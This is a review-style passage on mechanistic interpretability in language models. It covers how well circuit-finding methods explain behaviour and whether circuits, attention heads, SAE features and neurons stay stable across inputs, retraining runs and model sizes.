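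The third team scored complete paths from the input to the output instead of separate edges. This worked well in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02, but gave 0.57 in Qwen on the same task and 0.54 in Llama on arithmetic, where ordinary edge methods score close to 0. Arad and colleagues describe all submissions as comparable to the strongest baselines or better, but these two results contradict that. Paths might be the most natural unit for a step-by-step explanation, but this way of finding them doesn't yet work reliably.

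For single variables, the fourth team added nonlinear functions to DAS. The simpler version passes the learned features through tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. The other version also passes them through a small neural network during training.

| Variable in Llama 3.1 8B | DAS | With tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 / 83 | 84 / 89 |
| Country of a city | 58 / 64 | 70 / 79 |
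| Language of a city | 63 / 70 | 72 / 79 |
| Carried digit | 54 / 65 | 53 / 65 |

The gains are large for facts about cities, and the version with the extra network did about equally well. Nonlinearity didn't help with the carried digit, but the team submitted only the simpler version for that variable, so a more complex representation remains possible.

Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. In that case, the method computes the variable itself from the information in the vector. One control is to train the same method on a model with random weights. If it also finds the continent there, its score on the trained model doesn't show that the model represents the continent.

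### Is a small circuit an understood one?

Arithmetic in Llama is the clearest case where researchers have located a computation without explaining it. Edge circuits for this task have a distance of 0.00, so they match the model almost perfectly at nearly every size. But no method could show that the model carries a digit, and the researchers don't know which algorithm the circuits implement.

A faithful circuit may still contain the wrong edges. To check this, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. They measured how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where guessing would give about 0.5. Measuring each edge's effect exactly scored only 0.28, although the same procedure gave one of the best circuits in GPT-2 small. A method that needs less compute, which estimates the effect of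 replacing activations with averages, scored 0.78, although its circuits in GPT-2 small were poor (0.29). One small artificial model is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a low distance as proof that a circuit is the correct mechanism.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a circuit that is both small and understood. It studies subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". In Pythia-1B, which has about 131,000 MLP neurons, 18 neurons and a single attention head capture most of this behaviour. The head uses only one of its dimensions to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

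The explanation can be stated in one sentence, and it led to predictions beyond the sentences used to find it. The same circuit worked for other constructions, such as relative clauses, and for examples from Wikipedia. This is a stronger argument for the explanation than the count of 18. By contrast, some of the highest-scoring neurons in the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues were hard to interpret.

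The size of a circuit also depends on how much of the behaviour it has to explain. When Yao and colleagues tracked the circuit through training, they counted the neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on two measures. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they set the neurons to their averages. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they give the neurons their values from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number. If the preference is 3.5 for "The key" and −3.5 for "The keys", a sufficiency of 50% means that swapping the neurons' values brings it to 0, where the model favours neither verb.

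By this measure, the Pythia-1B circuit needed 42 neurons at step 8,000 of training, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, while the model's accuracy on agreement changed little. The two main attention heads early in training had also been replaced by a third by the end. The number of parts therefore applies to one version of a model, and another version could have a circuit twice as large for the same behaviour.

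## Do findings hold across inputs, training runs and models?

A circuit can change as training continues. A list of its parts can also be wrong for different texts, a retrained model or a larger one. A changed result means something different in each case.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| the input texts | the trained model | the model handles these texts differently, or the method picked other parts that work equally well |
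| the random start of training | architecture and data | training divided the work among the parts differently |
| the size of the model | often the data | larger models learn other solutions, or the same ones in other places |

### Many circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models copy rare words by a different mechanism than common ones. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target, which induction heads can do for any words. Four sets of prompts each use words from a single frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the model's training data, and a fifth set mixes the bands.

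For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers drew three samples of words per set and searched for a circuit on each sample, which gave them 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests the connections between components and removes any connection whose ablation changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold.

The circuits shared surprisingly few connections. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, which means that two circuits of 2,000 connections each would share about 1,070. Circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.385, and only 21–27% of a band's connections appeared in all three of its circuits. Most of the variation therefore came from the samples and the search, and very little from word frequency.

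Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other bands. In the largest model, accuracy was 88% on a circuit's own band and 86% on the others. They also replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with the stream from another prompt. In every model above 70 million parameters, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band changed that rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. The replacement results are stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the circuits' accuracy, because they don't depend on which connections ACDC kept.

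The tests might have found no difference because they can't detect different mechanisms, so the researchers built a task with two. A cue at the start of the prompt signals whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it memorised in training. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The circuits for the two rules overlapped little (Jaccard index 0.21), and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

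In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones, a gap the averages don't show. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words had more connections. When they repeated part of the study on subject-verb agreement, circuits again worked well across bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

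One of the paper's arguments is also weaker than it appears. The paper reports that connections found for only one band help the other bands almost as much as their own. In the largest model, adding them to the connections shared by all five sets raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. But in every model, the gain on their own band equals the whole difference in accuracy between the shared connections and the full circuit, even though the paper says elsewhere that connections found for one band contribute almost nothing. The experiment may have added all of a circuit's remaining connections, in which case it largely repeats the test of whole circuits.

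### Connections vary more than heads

In the largest model, the connections shared by all five sets reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy on their own. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. When several routes work equally well, a search may keep a different one each time, so keeping only the connections found in every run can lose them all. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs find. This takes a lot of computation, as their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

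The important heads were more stable. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads were in the core that all five sets share. Heads that mostly attend to the first token, or that spread their attention widely, accounted for a disproportionate share of the unstable connections. A claim that certain heads copy the word may therefore hold across samples even if a claim about the exact connections between them does not.

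The scoring method can hide this difference. A strict test keeps only the selected connections. Many studies use a looser test, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit. In the largest model, the looser test raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points. Makou and colleagues call this inflation, which is right if the claim is about connections. Keeping the whole head is reasonable for a claim about which heads matter, but the result is then not evidence about the selected connections.

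Even a perfect search might not find a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Makou and colleagues, listed all possible explanations of small networks trained on logical functions and found several circuits that made no errors, each with several valid interpretations. The results for Pythia suggest that the same problem exists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Heads whose role depends on the text

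A head can also belong to every circuit and still behave differently across texts. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a very small model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it.

The researchers then changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two layer-3 heads now attended mainly to "of", so it probably just attends to the preceding token. The other still attended to "friendly", but it did not attend to the verb in sentences like "He swung the bat", where the verb settles the meaning. Other heads, mostly in layer 6, did that. Someone who had tested only the original phrases could have called both layer-3 heads disambiguation heads.

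In Pythia-410M, several heads passed both tests. Rivière and Trott suggest that larger models have room for more abstract functions. But when they erased the query and key weights of the six most consistent heads, the model's representations matched human judgements of meaning almost as well as before, with no measurable effect at the best layer. The effect in Pythia-14M was about 30 times as large. A head can thus attend to the same kind of word in many contexts without contributing much to the result, perhaps because other heads do the same job.

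*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests whether a fixed set of heads keeps its influence when the input changes. Each prompt contains 200 Bs and Cs, and the experiment measures how much Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words shifts when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. Ablating a single head removed 91% of this shift when all the Bs came first, but ablating twelve heads removed only 66% when all the Cs came first.

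The selected heads kept most of their influence when the wording around the symbols changed, but sometimes lost it when the order of the symbols changed. The test replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count and measured how well this reproduced the shift. A score of 1 means the shift was reproduced exactly, and 0 means the replacement was no better than doing nothing. For sets of eight heads selected on one ordering and tested on another, scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

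Yet eight heads selected using only symbolic inputs, with "yes" and "no" as the answers, also affected accuracy on an English task. In that task, the model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open", and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. We therefore can't use how similar two inputs look to predict whether the same heads will matter for both.

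### Matching heads between refits

Comparing two training runs of a model is harder because researchers first have to match their attention heads. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the model computes, so heads with the same index in different runs need not correspond.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) match heads across models by where they attend. An attention weight refers to a pair of tokens, so it means the same thing in every model that reads the same prompt. They score each head in four steps.

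1. Run two refits on the same prompts and write each head's attention weights for a prompt p as one long list, A_i(p) for head i in the first refit and B_j(p) for head j in the second.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists and average it over the prompts: s_ij = average of A_i(p) · B_j(p) / (‖A_i(p)‖ ‖B_j(p)‖).
3. Compare head i with every head in the same layer of the second refit, and keep the highest s_ij.
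4. Repeat this for all the other refits and average the results.

If a head's best match scores 0.9 in one refit and 0.7 in another, its stability is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. A score of 1 would mean every refit has a head with exactly the same attention pattern.

Bali and colleagues trained models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, using one of two optimisers. They count each of these 24 combinations as an architecture and trained 50 refits of each. They also trained five refits of GPT-2 small with each optimiser, for a total of 26 architectures and 1,210 models.

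Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads matched best in the same layer, although those in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

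Unstable heads may still be important. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones in the same layer. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support ignoring heads that don't recur.

### What a stability of 0.70 means

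The score depends partly on how varied the heads in a layer are. If all eight heads in a layer mostly attend to the first token, each will have a nearly perfect match in every refit, even if they move quite different information. Several heads can also match the same partner, because the method doesn't require one-to-one pairs. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble each other more than heads in the middle do, so some of the dip in the middle may occur because those heads are more distinctive and a good match is harder to find by chance. Comparing each head's best match with its average similarity to the other heads in the layer would help separate this effect from real differences between refits.

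The stability score also fell sharply with prompt length when the researchers cut the same 20 texts to between 5 and 50 words. They suggest that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. A simpler reason to expect some decline is that, at the first position, every head has to put all its attention on the only token available. This forces heads to agree at one position in five when a prompt has 5 tokens, but at only one in fifty when it has 50. The score of 0.70 therefore describes a model on a particular set of prompts and shouldn't be compared with scores from prompts of a different length.

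A high score also doesn't establish that two heads have the same function, because the method considers only where they attend.

Adding weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, made heads more stable in the deeper models and in all models without MLP layers. The models predicted about as well as they did without it. If this also holds for large models, developers could make heads more stable without making predictions much worse. Bali and colleagues suspect that uncontrolled growth of the weights causes some of the instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the 8-layer models, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. The perfect correlations they report for 2-layer models are uninformative, because each is based on only two points, which always lie on a line.

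### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

Bali and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that write to it, but they used a different measure for it. Its coordinates have no fixed meaning, so they couldn't compare the vectors of two refits entry by entry. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model arranges the prompts relative to each other. If K_ab is the similarity of prompts a and b in one refit and L_ab their similarity in another, both centred so that their averages are zero, then

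CKA = Σ K_ab L_ab / √(Σ K_ab² × Σ L_ab²)

Suppose one refit represents two prompts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The vectors differ, but the second pair is the first pair rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation doesn't change the distance between the prompts, so CKA gives the maximum score of 1.

The scores for heads and for the residual stream can't be compared directly, even though both measures reach 1 for a perfect match. The head measure compares attention patterns one head at a time, while CKA compares whole residual stream vectors, taken in each layer after the heads have added their outputs but before the MLP layer has. A CKA of 0.9 is therefore not evidence that the stream is more stable than a head that scores 0.7. A fairer test would also apply CKA to the heads' outputs, separately and all together.

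The conclusion may still be right. If two refits must both write a total of 3 along some direction, one may split it between two heads as 1 + 2 and the other as 2.5 + 0.5. The residual stream is then the same even though the heads differ. But a high CKA doesn't mean that individual directions carry over. A researcher who finds a direction for refusal in one refit can't simply add the same vector to another, because the direction may be rotated in the second model.

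### Learned features and neurons

Retraining an SAE on the same model can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the SAE's random initialisation between runs. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature found in only one run may still be useful, since intervening on it may change the model's behaviour as predicted. But the variation is a reason not to treat any one SAE's features as the definitive list of the model's concepts.

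*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

We can't use these figures to rank the units. The 0.70 for heads is an average similarity, while the 30% and the 1–5% are shares of units that passed a threshold. The SAE result doesn't involve refits. Groups of neurons may also agree even when single neurons don't, since two refits could carry the same information in different combinations of neurons.

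### Similar times, different places

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers should say in what respect they expect a finding to carry over to other models, and proposes five such respects.

| Respect | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | every model has a head that does this job |
| Development | the head appears after about 2 billion training tokens |
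| Position | the head is about halfway through the layers |
| Relation | the head comes after another head whose output it uses |
| Configuration | the head's weights lie in a particular region of weight space |

Trott studied the development and position of heads that attend to the previous token, using nine retrained versions of each of four Pythia models (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each head's score was the average attention weight it put on the preceding token across sentences from ten stories. At each of 16 points in training, Trott recorded the highest score of any head in the model.

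In all four sizes, this score began to rise sharply around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some refits and layer 4 in others, and their relative depth was largely inconsistent between sizes.

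Any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will be highly correlated, so the agreement in timing doesn't show that the curves match in detail. Trott also followed the highest score at each point in training, so the head that provided it could have changed. Trott notes that the study measures attention and doesn't test what the heads contribute to predictions, so the recurring behaviour is not yet evidence of a recurring function.

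Still, a function can be universal even if its location varies. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so differences in numbering are trivial. Its layer matters more, because a head can use only what earlier layers have written. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but the two could be in layers 5 and 3 of one model and layers 7 and 4 of another. In such a circuit, we should expect the relation between the heads to recur more reliably than their positions.

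Trott treats a shared function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same, and the other respects as further evidence. But this requirement is easy to meet if the description is vague. "Attends to the previous token" fits many heads, including the one that attended to "of" in "friendly sort of lamb". Finding the same function in another model is more informative when researchers have described it precisely.

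### When instability matters

Trott distinguishes research that aims to describe one model from research that seeks general conclusions about language models. For the first kind, a head is no worse a unit of study if a retrained model lacks it. A company deploys one set of weights, so an auditor who shows that a certain head makes that model reveal private data has found something important, even if the head wouldn't reappear after retraining.

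Instability across inputs is more serious for the same auditor, who needs to know what the head will do on untested text. The auditor also needs a stable method. If a second search of the same model produces a different circuit, or a second SAE lacks the relevant feature, the auditor can't assume a part is harmless just because the first search left it out.

Refits matter when researchers want to learn about something beyond the model. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit in that model may correctly explain its predictions, but if other refits predict equally well without that circuit, it is poor evidence about the disease itself.

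If functions recur across models, researchers can look for known heads in a new model instead of starting again. Trott argues that even if automated methods could analyse every new model from scratch, we would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results. When a developer replaces a monitored model with a retrained version, the head that the monitor reads may now be in another layer, or several heads may share its function. The developer then has to find it again by its function and repeat the ablations before relying on it.
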